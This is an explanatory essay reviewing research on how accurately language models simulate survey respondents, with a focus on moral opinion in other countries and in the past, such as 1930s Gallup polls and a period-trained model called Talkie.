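Most of these results come from models that are now obsolete. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 250 questions from polls in nine countries. Pollsters had conducted all of them in October and early November 2026, after the models' training, so no model could have memorised the results. The team asked for percentages directly and expressed each model's accuracy as a number of people:

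worth = average variance of one person's answer ÷ the model's average squared error

Each of the sixteen models was as accurate, on average, as a poll of somewhere between 7 and 49 people chosen at random. On a question that divides people 60 to 40, a poll of 49 is typically off by about 7 percentage points and a poll of 7 by about 18. A researcher could therefore usually use the best model to learn whether a practice has wide support, but not whether support has risen by three points.

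Averages also hide some very bad answers. On an older set of 961 survey questions, the worst tenth of answers accounted for half of the best model's squared error. That model, Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents on the whole set, but as accurate as a sample of 345 on questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American study, probably because the published results were in its training data. Researchers who test models on old polls have to rule out such memorisation.

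Asking several models the same question is a poor check. On the older surveys, all sixteen models combined were as informative as 25 respondents, hardly more than the best model alone. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time. Bang and colleagues suspect that the models draw on the same public record and miss the same information. If three commercial chatbots agree about what Victorian mill workers thought of strikes, they may agree only because they learned from the same books.

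Including real answers in the prompt helped far more. For subgroups such as young voters, the best model given only the question was as accurate as a survey of 27 members of the group. When the prompt also included the result for the whole population, it was as accurate as a survey of 163. This qualifies the finding of machine bias, because a model's errors about a group were closely related to its errors about the whole population. For 1820, there is no whole-population result to include in the prompt.

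Newer models can overstate the differences between people as well as understate them. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans answered two questions about vaccines. Only 4 percent of participants disagreed that vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 34 percent, and its answers varied more than the real ones, while GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would disagree. A quarter of participants chose the neutral answer, but the models predicted it for only 0 to 5 percent. Huang and Lee suggest that the models infer a position from each profile, even though some real people don't have one. Models simulating farm labourers of 1820 could likewise give them all firm views on a parliamentary dispute they had barely heard of.

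Their main experiment changed the prompt from a casual description to a formal survey record. For the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, this improved the match between Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions and individual answers by 0.046 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises near misses less than larger errors. It also moved the predicted distribution further from the real one, by 0.036 of a step on a three-point scale. Both changes are small, and most prompt changes that clearly affected a distribution improved it. But a researcher who chose a prompt because it accurately predicted the views of individuals, such as the few mill owners whose letters survive, could still make the simulated distribution of opinion less accurate.

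Individuals are hard to predict from social categories. Ku and colleagues used a Taiwanese election survey of 1,206 people. A simple statistical model given only respondents' demographics predicted 47.0 percent of their answers, while always guessing the most common answer predicted 46.6 percent. Given 28 of a person's other answers as well, the best language model reached 52.1 percent, and a conventional statistical method trained on the survey reached 58.3 percent. The conventional method also produced too little variation, so some loss of variation occurs whenever a predictor lacks information and defaults to typical answers. A persona such as "a draper in London, aged 40" gives a model very little information. A few of the draper's known opinions would help more than further details of his age and trade.

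Larger models may be part of the remedy. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, evaluated 85 models trained on the same web text with up to a hundredfold difference in computing power. Predictions of opinion in the World Values Survey improved steadily with computing power. Tests on 35 other models suggested that progress would be slower for populations that seldom appear in English web text. General ability explained 60 percent of the differences in how well these models simulated Canadians, but only 6 percent for Pakistanis. Ziems and colleagues left out models with post-training because it tends to narrow the range of opinion, so their forecast doesn't directly cover commercial chatbots. Those chatbots still have some older problems. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large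 US survey and found weak results for subgroups and severe sensitivity to the wording of prompts.

### From the living to the dead

Sceptics can use these tests to argue against simulating the past:

1. Simulated respondents make substantial errors even about living people, whose real answers researchers can collect.
2. The causes of those errors affect simulations of the past at least as much.
3. For most of the past, researchers can neither find the errors nor correct them.
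4. Simulated respondents from the past therefore deserve less trust than simulated respondents from the present.

The first premise is true for subgroups, the spread of opinion and precise percentages. It is much less true for broad averages, which the best models now estimate about as well as a small poll does.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Outsiders wrote most of what survives about the poor, and models do worse on populations that appear little in their training text. *Position* (2025), a defence of simulation as a research method, mentions historical counterfactuals as one possible use. Yet Ku and colleagues report that leading advocates of simulation see settings unlike the training text as the most fundamental obstacle. The premise has exceptions. A present-day model has been trained on accounts of how famous controversies of the past turned out, so it could be more accurate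 about the abolition petitions than about next week's poll. But that accuracy would come from the work of historians, which the researcher could read directly.

Supporters of period-trained models can argue more convincingly that these models may make different errors. They lack most later knowledge, and the versions without conversational training avoid one likely cause of flattening. But those errors may not be smaller, and period-trained models are still much weaker than commercial ones.

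Different errors could still be useful. Bang and colleagues show that averaging two equally accurate sources multiplies their worth by

2 ÷ (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.8, which is typical of the strong present-day models, the second source adds 11 percent. At 0.2 it would add 67 percent. A period-trained model that was as accurate as a commercial one, and wrong about different things, would therefore be a valuable partner for it. Nobody can calculate ρ without real answers, though, so researchers would first have to measure it in years that have some, such as the early years of opinion polling. Until then, a disagreement between the two models is a good reason to go back to the sources, but agreement between them proves little.

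The third premise means that a researcher can't tell an accurate simulation of the past from an inaccurate one. That is reason enough to trust such simulations less, even though the premise doesn't make them less accurate. The conclusion therefore holds for most claims about what share of a past population approved of something, and most strongly for groups that left few texts.

Errors in a model's estimates do less damage to comparisons. The 70 survey experiments that Michael Varnum cited in support of historical simulation measured how much people's answers changed when they read or heard something different. If a model overstates approval by ten points in both versions of a question, the error cancels out when a researcher subtracts one result from the other. A historian might therefore learn more by asking how much harsher simulated clergymen become when a debtor has hidden his silver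 than by asking what percentage of them would have sent him to prison.

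## Simulating the moral views of other countries

Simulating a Nigerian or a Russian poses some of the same problems as simulating a Victorian. Most of a model's training text comes from people unlike the person being simulated, and much of the text about that person's group comes from outsiders. But researchers can ask living Nigerians and Russians what they think, so they can check these simulations against a whole population. Foreign views are the closest case to past views where such a check is possible.

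### Is divorce ever justifiable?

Researchers usually take real answers from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults in dozens of countries, mostly in their homes. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. In one part, interviewers name 19 actions, including divorce, abortion, cheating on taxes and the death penalty, and ask whether each can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". People answer on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

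Researchers often reduce the answers to one number per country and action. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) converts each answer *x* to a scale from −1 to 1, which amounts to

score = (x − 5.5) ÷ 4.5

and then averages the scores. It gives people who said "don't know" a score of 0, as though they stood exactly halfway between condemning divorce and accepting it. An average near 0 could therefore come from a country that is divided, lukewarm or unsure.

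The survey also records people's moral judgments but not their reasons, so it can test only part of a moral outlook. A Moroccan and a Swede might both rate divorce at 6, the Moroccan because religious law permits it as a last resort and the Swede because marriage is a private matter.

### Whose views a model gives by default

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked one of OpenAI's GPT models each question in the survey 1,000 times, without naming a country. They compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across 49 countries, the similarity fell as cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70. Cultural distance therefore accounted for about half the variation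 in similarity (0.70² = 0.49).

Atari and colleagues describe people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies as psychologically unusual by both historical and global standards. If so, a present-day model's default answers are probably far from those of most past societies too. Mohammad Atari later co-wrote the proposal to study people of the past by questioning models trained on historical text. The two positions are compatible because training on different text is one way to move a model away from these defaults.

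A model's default values can also alter how it summarises other people's texts. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*. Between June and October 2021, they asked an early GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works. More than 93 percent of the model's training data was in English, and its developers had done little to adjust its behaviour after training. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice, and turned Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into a case for controlling immigration. Summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because many countries had negotiated the wording.

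The team chose its texts by hand and did not estimate how often such changes occur, and the original model no longer exists. Still, a historian who uses a newer model to summarise a thousand sermons should check some of the summaries against the sermons, since the model could introduce modern values before any simulation begins.

### Asking in the country's own language

A researcher can ask a model for another country's moral views by naming the country, writing the question in its language, or describing an individual's background. Using the language seems the least artificial method. Turkish speakers wrote much of the Turkish text a model learns from, so a question in Turkish might draw out Turkish opinions.

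Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with 13 of the survey's actions. They asked gpt-4o-mini about each one ten times in every language that interviewers had used, and never named a country. They then calculated

country score = Σ (share of interviews in a language) × (model's average answer in that language)

For Switzerland, the answers in German count for 70 percent, those in French for 25 percent and those in Italian for 5 percent. The model's answers changed with the language, but they matched the local population best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

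The errors depended on the subject. The model rated bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging harshly almost everywhere, and more harshly than real people did. Political violence had little support in any country, but the model often rated it near the middle of the scale. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered in the range typical of Western countries, whatever the language.

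Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of this last error. In their results section, they describe the model as stricter than people outside the West, but in their discussion they imply that it was more permissive. The second reading fits better, because Western populations accept these behaviours more than others do. Either way, the model showed much less variation between countries than the survey did.

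The method can't distinguish countries that share a language. Interviewers in Argentina, Chile and Mexico all used Spanish, so the three countries receive identical simulated scores. gpt-4o-mini is also a small model from an earlier generation, but newer models do little better when language is the only clue. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found that switching from English to the local language moved three of four models slightly further from the survey answers. A historian who writes a question in the English of 1820 is relying on a similar clue, and probably shouldn't expect the wording alone to make a model express the morals of that time.

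### Naming the country

An early test of country prompts produced a striking error. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) put 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls to a model built by Anthropic. One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. With no country named, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave 73.9 percent, and its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

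About 31 percent of real Russians chose that answer, almost the same share as Americans, and 42.1 percent called such sex acceptable. The model assigned only 0.5 percent to "acceptable". Its answers were nearly unanimous where real Russians were divided, and they showed a moral difference between Russia and the United States that did not exist. Across all the questions, though, naming a country did move the model's answers towards that country's, while asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not.

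Later studies confirm that naming a country often helps. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Tao and colleagues, who found that naming the country brought newer GPT models closer to survey results for 71 to 81 percent of 107 countries and territories, but did not help for the rest.

The size of the improvement matters as well as how often it occurs. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave all 19 moral questions to ten American and ten Chinese models. They first rescaled each set of answers to show which actions a person or model found more justifiable than others. They then compared a person's answers *a* with a model's answers *b* by

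similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score is 1 when the patterns are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. All twenty models resembled Americans more than Chinese people, by about 0.30 on average. Using a person's own language raised the similarity by 0.042, and telling the model that it had the person's nationality raised it by 0.038. Both effects are real but far too small to remove the American slant. The Chinese models also had this slant, which Haslett and colleagues tentatively attribute to English training text and to post-training methods designed in the United States.

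Wedgwood and colleagues help to explain why some studies find more benefit than others. They compared several ways of mentioning a country, using 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. For each prompt, they calculated

improvement = distance before the prompt − distance after it

where distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's answer lies from the real distribution of answers. The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37.

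| Model | Local language only | "I am from Egypt" | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | "How would someone from Egypt answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking the model to predict answers worked better than asking it to role-play in three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, prediction more than doubled the improvement and did better in all 13 cases. Having a model speak as a mill owner may therefore be a less accurate way to find out what he thought than asking it to predict his views. Gemini's narrow lead over GPT-5.4 means little, because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction questions, compared with 97 percent for GPT-5.4.

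Even the best prompt removed only about a fifth of the original distance. Part of the remaining distance was unavoidable because Wedgwood and colleagues collected only one answer for each combination of model, question, country and prompt, and one answer can't match the range of views in a country where people disagree.

Predictions can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with answers from 90,802 people. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), the models overestimated the overall moral concern of Westerners and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. In most countries, the models underestimated how much people cared about purity, meaning sanctity and the avoidance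 of degradation. A further test, using local languages in nine non-English-speaking countries, also found that the models underestimated non-Western concern.

The participants answered online, so they may be better educated and more connected to the wider world than other people in their countries. Even so, the result suggests that adjusting every foreign answer in the same direction would make some of them less accurate. The 2023 model portrayed Russians as stricter about sex than they are, while these models portrayed many non-Western populations as more relaxed about purity than they are.

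Larger models aren't reliably better than smaller ones at simulating a country's moral views. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested country personas on a moral questionnaire. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had larger errors than the 8-billion-parameter one for countries as different as Belgium, Russia, Egypt and Nigeria. For the same countries, the larger Mistral model had much smaller errors than the smaller one.

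A country prompt describes at most a typical citizen. To reproduce disagreement within a country, researchers can give the model individual backgrounds, as in silicon sampling. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this in 2024 with survey respondents from Egypt and the United States. Demographic details alone may add little, as the Taiwanese election survey showed. So for a question about divorce, a background might also mention whether the person attends a mosque or has a divorced sister.

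### Facts that mark a group out

A model could learn what makes a country look unusual without learning how people there think. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) raise this problem with datasets that collect cultural "facts" from online discussion. The facts usually take the form "In this group, this belief is widely accepted". People tend to write such sentences when a difference has struck them, for example after a culture shock abroad. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the datasets mainly record the writers' stereotypes and omit beliefs that nobody thought worth mentioning.

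A stereotype can also outlast the people it once described. One example is the "authentic" Pittsburgher, who is unpretentious and fond of sports. The image grew out of the city's immigrant, industrial working class, but many residents now work in health care or higher education.

Polls in the Philippines have found about half of adults in favour of legalising divorce for couples who cannot be reconciled. A model that had learned only the country's reputation abroad, for Catholicism and for denying most couples a divorce, would simulate a Filipino who calls divorce a sin. A Filipino woman, even a devout one, might reason from the cost of an annulment, a husband who has started another family overseas, or what her parents would say. Much of this debate takes place in Filipino, Cebuano and other local languages, among people who have no reason to explain that their country is Catholic.

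A model can correctly predict the most common answer in a country but give reasons that people there are unlikely to give. Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Turkey would answer a question about whether a government may ban calls for violent protest. The model said yes, as did 57 percent of Turkish respondents. But its reasons included Turkey's weak protection of free speech and a common "deference to authority". A Turk who supports such a ban is more likely to say that riots get people killed. The prompt invited an outsider's explanation by asking about "someone from Turkey", so the answer doesn't prove that the model was unable to give an insider's reasons. When Durmus and colleagues asked in Turkish without naming the country, however, the model said that a government may not ban such calls and described free expression as a fundamental human right.

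Some tests word their prompts as an outsider would. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) measured the probabilities that small, older models gave to the endings of sentences such as "People in Germany believe abortion is ethically wrong". Each score was the log probability of the approving word minus that of the condemning one. The scores correlated only weakly with survey answers, which is unsurprising for models of that size. Even a strong model might score well by knowing what others write about Germans, since Germans arguing about abortion seldom begin with "People in Germany believe".

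The criticism applies less to large models than to the datasets Zhou and colleagues had in mind, because pretraining text also includes what members of a group write to each other. Still, the successes that Wedgwood and colleagues found largely fit the criticism. Models improved most on religion and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, whose differences from the English-speaking world are well known. They did poorly on trust in institutions, and GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. For Britain, Canada and the United States, its best prompt improved results by only 0.010 to 0.025. Those countries needed smaller adjustments to begin with, but the models often adjusted the wrong answers.

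Models may respond similarly to historical prompts. "Victorian" is a strong label, like "Jordanian", but the change in English opinion between 1880 and 1900 is more like the difference between Canada and the United States. A model could easily exaggerate or miss that change.

### Where past and foreign speakers differ

Tests of how well models simulate the moral views of other countries can make them look better at simulating the past than they are. The results of the World Values Survey are public, so a model's training data may include a summary of what Egyptians said about divorce. No such summary exists for England in 1840. Simulating the past also requires a model to set aside later knowledge, which these tests don't measure, because an Egyptian living today can realistically know about the Second World War and the contraceptive pill.

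In other respects, the comparison may be too pessimistic. A simulated Londoner of 1840 speaks a language that models handle well, and many Londoners of the time left books and newspapers in it. A living speaker of Hausa may be less well represented. However, training on more local text helps only if the model is good enough to use it. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais, a small model built for Arabic. Its predictions for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco moved away from the survey answers by 0.022 on average, while GPT-5.4's moved closer by 0.114. Period-trained models are also small and could have the same problem.

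The greatest difference from simulating past eras is that living people can object. If chatbots misrepresent Filipinos, interviewers can go back and ask the Filipinos they interviewed to explain their answers. Filipinos can also publish replies, which developers may include in the next model's training text. Africans under colonial rule likewise disputed what officials had recorded as their customs. A laundress who died in 1850 can't respond, and although archivists may still find a letter or court statement of hers, only outsiders can write anything new about her.

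## Comparing simulated moral verdicts with past opinion polls

Past opinion polls are the most direct check on a simulated moral outlook, because they include people who never published anything and count how many held each view. In 1936, for example, George Gallup's interviewers asked Americans whether they approved of a wife earning money in business or industry if her husband was "capable of supporting her". Gallup reported that 18 percent approved and 72 percent disapproved.

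Gallup's published polls begin in 1935, and the General Social Survey has asked national samples of Americans about moral issues since 1972. No comparable polls exist from before 1935. Magazines ran straw polls, in which they mailed out ballots and counted those returned. The best known, run by the Literary Digest, predicted that Alf Landon would win the presidency in 1936, but Franklin Roosevelt carried all but two states. *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* concludes that the prediction failed because most of Roosevelt's supporters did not return their ballots. A straw poll on a moral question could be just as wrong, and no election result would reveal the error.

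Early scientific polls need correction too. *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s* (Berinsky, Powell and colleagues, 2011) explains that interviewers filled quotas, and that Gallup set his to resemble voters because he wanted to predict elections. A Gallup sample from December 1940 was 33 percent women, 3 percent African American and 12 percent Southern, compared with 50, 9 and 25 percent in that year's census. Interviewers also preferred safe districts and approachable people, so almost 30 percent of a typical sample had been to college, compared with about 11 percent of the population.

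Berinsky and colleagues prepared individual answers from more than 400 polls of 1936 to 1945, with weights to correct for imbalances such as the shortage of women and Southerners. The weights raised the share of Democrats by four points on average but hardly changed estimated support for conscription, because the two shortages had skewed it in opposite directions. But weights can't recover the range of views in a group that interviewers barely sampled. Newswise reports that the first major national poll to focus on Black Americans with a sample large enough to analyse was in 1969.

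Even the result on working wives is uncertain. *Gallups galore*, a selection from the published volumes of Gallup's polls, gives a shorter wording of the question and reports that 82 percent answered no, ten points more than on Gallup's own page. Leaving out people with no opinion would not explain the difference, since the share answering no would then be 72 ÷ (18 + 72), or 80 percent. The discrepancy affects tests of exact percentages but not tests of which side had the majority.

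Disapproval of working wives later fell sharply. In 1969, Gallup found that 40 percent disapproved. The GSS then asked almost the same question, and disapproval was 34 percent in 1972 and 19 percent in 1994, according to SSRIC, a source of teaching material for social scientists. When YouGov recently asked again, 88 percent approved.

PBS's *Women at Work* argues that the situation behind the question also changed. Early in the century, a husband's income could usually support a family at the standard expected of his class, and housework was an enormous burden. Many people thought an employed wife took a job from another family's breadwinner. The 1936 figures don't include these reasons, so researchers still need texts from the period to judge the reasoning in a simulated answer.

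### Filling the years a survey missed

Repeated surveys can show whether a model changes its answers with the date. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested six present-day models, including GPT-5.4, on pairs of survey questions that differed only in the year. The models had to predict the percentage of respondents choosing each answer, in surveys covering 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Canadian opinion on abortion, for example, shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 predicted similar results for both years.

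In 80 to 87 percent of the pairs where opinion had moved at least moderately, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the result from just one of the two years. Each prediction was closer to its own year's result in only 9 to 15 percent of these pairs. The models followed the direction of the larger changes but underestimated their size.

Giving a model real survey answers from the year in question helps much more than putting a date in the prompt. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used such answers for retrodiction, estimating what a survey would have found in a year when it did not ask a particular question. They worked with 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 GSS questions from 1972 to 2021, all reduced to two options such as agree and disagree.

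Kim and Lee's system represents each question, respondent and year by 50 numbers. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, processes the wording of the question. They left its weights unchanged and trained a layer that turns its output into the question's 50 numbers. The numbers for respondents and years start at random, and training adjusts them until they help predict known answers, so people who answer alike end up with similar numbers. Another network combines the three sets to estimate the probability that a particular person would agree.

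The national estimate for question *q* in year *y* is then, apart from a small final correction,

share(q, y) = Σ wᵢ × P(agree | q, i, y)

where the sum runs over everyone interviewed that year and wᵢ is person *i*'s survey weight, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. Silicon sampling uses a similar sum, but its personas contain little beyond a few social categories. Kim and Lee's system learns about each person from the other questions that person answered.

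To test the system, the researchers hid about a tenth of the question-year combinations. Given one answer that agreed and one that disagreed, the system assigned the agreeing answer the higher probability 86 percent of the time. Its national estimates fell within 3 percentage points of the real result in 50.6 percent of cases and within 5 points in 73.6 percent. When the researchers instead hid a question in every year, only 17.5 percent of estimates came within 5 points. The method therefore depends on answers to the same question from another year.

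Kim and Lee also compared their estimates with other organisations' polls from the Roper Center archive. For 624 combinations of question and year that the GSS had not covered, the correlation was 0.79 and the average error was 12 points. The estimates were almost as close to the other pollsters' results as the GSS itself was. When the GSS and another pollster had asked the same question in the same year, their results had a correlation of 0.82 and differed by 11.2 points on average. These differences also show that a single poll isn't an exact measurement of past opinion.

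Estimating opinion between two surveys is easier than estimating it before the first one. If the GSS asked a question in 2000 and 2004, the results limit what is plausible for 2002. Kim and Lee's average error was 3.4 points for such gaps and 4.6 points for years before a question first appeared in the training data. The second figure is still good, but even for those years the system had data on how people interviewed at the time answered other questions.

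In their experiments, the system's success at ranking answers fell from 86 to 72 percent when they shuffled the numbers representing respondents, but by less than one point when they shuffled the numbers for years. Most of what the system uses to reconstruct 1985 therefore comes from the people interviewed in 1985. It has no respondents from before 1972, so it can't reconstruct 1950 the same way, let alone 1820. The individual records that Berinsky and colleagues restored might make a similar method possible for 1936 to 1945.

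Estimates of past support for same-sex marriage are also hard to check and interpret. Kim and Lee had GSS answers about a right to marry only from 2006 to 2018, and they used the system to estimate support back to 1972. The estimates followed the rise in support in 16 archived polls from 1992 onwards, but those polls can't be used to check the estimates for the first twenty years. The system also learned how attitudes to same-sex marriage relate to other attitudes from the answers of people who had lived through a public debate about it, whereas many Americans in 1972 had probably never considered the question. An estimate for that year may describe how they would have answered an interviewer, but it doesn't show that they already had an opinion.

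The language model helps most when a question has few past poll results. Overall, fitting a simple trend line to each question's past results worked about as well as Kim and Lee's system. But a trend line needs at least two years of results, while the system could work from one, with an average error of 5.1 points. The system was less accurate for poorer people and racial minorities. Although it was trained on data from thousands of real people, it still flattened most groups, understating the disagreement within them.

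### A 1936 question for a model of 1930

In *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026), Hiromu Yakura and colleagues asked Talkie old survey questions, then studied how talking to it affected living people. Talkie has a 1930 cutoff, so it is unlikely to have memorised Gallup's polls, though a present-day model might have.

They started with about 420 survey wordings, mostly Gallup questions from 1935 to 1969, and a separate list of 44 from the General Social Survey (GSS). They kept questions that asked for a moral judgment and would make sense both in 1930 and now. Of the 41 that passed their checks, they chose eight from Gallup and four from the GSS. The subjects included contraception, the death penalty, spanking, euthanasia, interracial marriage, sex before marriage and women in high office.

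The team then turned each question into an unfinished sentence without moral vocabulary, so that the judgment had to come from the model. For the 1936 question on working wives, the sentence described a married woman taking a paid job although her husband could support the household, and ended "is __, because __". Small changes in wording mattered. Talkie took an early phrase about a woman ending a pregnancy to mean childbirth, so the team added the word "deliberately".

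The researchers asked Talkie for a one-word judgment and then, separately, for a reason, because when the sentence continued with "because", Talkie tended to repeat its verdict as the reason. They sampled each item 25 times, favoured the side Talkie took most often, and selected one coherent answer from the samples without editing it. Talkie called spanking "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences were hostile to harmony.

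Yakura and colleagues then compared Talkie's majority verdicts with the oldest available poll on each of the eight Gallup subjects. The two were on the same side for five of the eight. Leaving out abortion, where the 1962 poll asked about particular circumstances and Talkie's sentence did not, they agreed on five of seven. If a model picked a side at random each time, its chances of doing at least as well would be

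P(5 or more of 8) = (56 + 28 + 8 + 1) ÷ 2⁸ = 93 ÷ 256 = 36%

P(5 or more of 7) = (21 + 7 + 1) ÷ 2⁷ = 29 ÷ 128 = 23%

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get each possible number of matches. Talkie would have needed seven matches out of eight for the chance of doing that well by guessing to fall below 5 percent, so its result is compatible with guessing.

The result is also compatible with Talkie being fairly accurate, because every poll was taken after its cutoff, in some cases decades after. If Talkie condemned something that most Americans accepted in the 1960s, it might still have been right about 1930. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence about the model's "voice", not as a test of opinion in 1930. They also say that no survey from the 1930s exists for these topics, but this is wrong, because their own questions on working wives and birth control date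 from 1936. Talkie's answers to those two questions would be the most informative, but they report only totals.

GPT-5.5, the present-day model in the study, took the opposite side from Talkie on ten of the twelve items, so it matched the polls on at most five of the eight Gallup subjects. But it was giving its own verdicts, so this result doesn't show how well it would have done if asked to answer as an American of 1930.

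Matching the most common answer is a weak standard. Saha and colleagues note that in Bangladesh the share of people calling army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1 percent in 1996 to 38.9 percent in 2018, yet "very bad" remained the most common answer. In about two-thirds of the cases where opinion had shifted, the most common answer stayed the same. A model could therefore get the most common answer right on every question and still miss most of the disagreement and most of the change in opinion.

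A stronger test would compare the model's percentages with weighted poll results on dozens of questions from the late 1930s. The later versions of Ranke-4B suit these dates better than Talkie, but newspapers printed Gallup's findings from 1935 onward, so researchers would first have to search the training text for them. If a present-day model with a period prompt did equally well, the polls would give no reason to prefer the period-trained model.

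### Were people better a century ago?

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions put to Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 percent of the questions, most respondents said morality had declined, and they said so about as often in early surveys as in late ones. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

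Mastroianni and Gilbert argue that this belief is an illusion. They found 107 further survey questions, asked repeatedly between 1965 and 2020, about how people behaved at the time, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in the answers. They suggest that people notice bad behaviour by strangers more than good behaviour, but bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the past seems kinder than the present.

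Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* objects that most of the evidence for stability covers only about 2000 to 2015. The essay also points to a GSS question on whether most people can be trusted. Over roughly fifty years, the share saying yes fell from about 45 to 30 percent, although the year explained only 0.8 percent of the variation. Both figures can be true. If the share falls steadily, the part of the variation that the year explains is

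(0.15² ÷ 12) ÷ (0.375 × 0.625) = 0.008

where 0.15 is the size of the fall, 0.375 is the average share saying yes, and 0.625 is the average share saying no. People interviewed in the same year differ so much that even a large change between years explains little of the total. A fall in trust does not prove that people became less trustworthy, but it does show that Mastroianni and Gilbert's measure can make a substantial change look negligible.

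The essay's other main objection is that the questions leave out sex, religion, patriotism and hard work. Someone taught in 1940 that morality meant chastity and churchgoing could correctly observe that Americans now do worse by those standards. Mastroianni and Gilbert deliberately excluded subjects whose moral importance had changed or was in dispute. Their claim is more convincing if it covers only everyday kindness and honesty in recent decades.

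Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking to Talkie would weaken the belief in decline. They recruited 240 adults in Britain and the United States and randomly assigned 121 to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good". They then chatted with their model and tried to predict its verdict and reason on four of the twelve subjects. They had up to three attempts at each subject and received a score after every attempt. After another chat, they repeated the ratings. The median session lasted 22 minutes.

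| People being rated | Before Talkie | After Talkie | Before GPT-5.5 | After GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| 20 years ago | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.45 |
| Today (calculated from the reported differences) | 4.69 | 4.73 | 4.93 | 4.85 |

After talking to Talkie, participants on average no longer thought that people a century ago had valued goodness more than people do now. The gap between their ratings of past and present people narrowed by 0.79 points more than in the GPT-5.5 group. Because the team assigned participants at random and registered its plan beforehand, this difference is good evidence that talking to Talkie changed participants' answers.

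It is much less clear that the session corrected an error. Mastroianni and Gilbert's evidence of stable morality starts in 1965, and they say no objective records of everyday morality exist from before then. Nobody knows what rating people in the 1920s deserved for valuing kindness, so we can't tell whether 4.66 is closer to the truth than 5.49. The evidence against decline is strongest for the past 20 years, yet after talking to Talkie, participants still saw a decline of about half a point over that period.

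The choice of topics probably explains much of the change. Participants spent the session on disputed questions about race, sex, punishment and women's roles, and for the four GSS topics the team had favoured questions on which opinion had moved most. In the chats, participants often asked Talkie about women's rights, racial equality and homosexuality. They then rated how much people of the time valued kindness and honesty. But a white American of 1930 could oppose interracial marriage and still value honesty and help his neighbours. Participants might reasonably think less of his morals overall, but they had learned little about his everyday conduct. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of topics may have caused part of the effect.

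They also acknowledge that the two models differ in size, style and ability, and that participants knew which kind of model they were talking to. Being told that a model represents 1930 may itself make people think of the period's prejudices. They measured the effect only minutes after the session. They propose repeating the study with Talkie's web-trained twin as the comparison.

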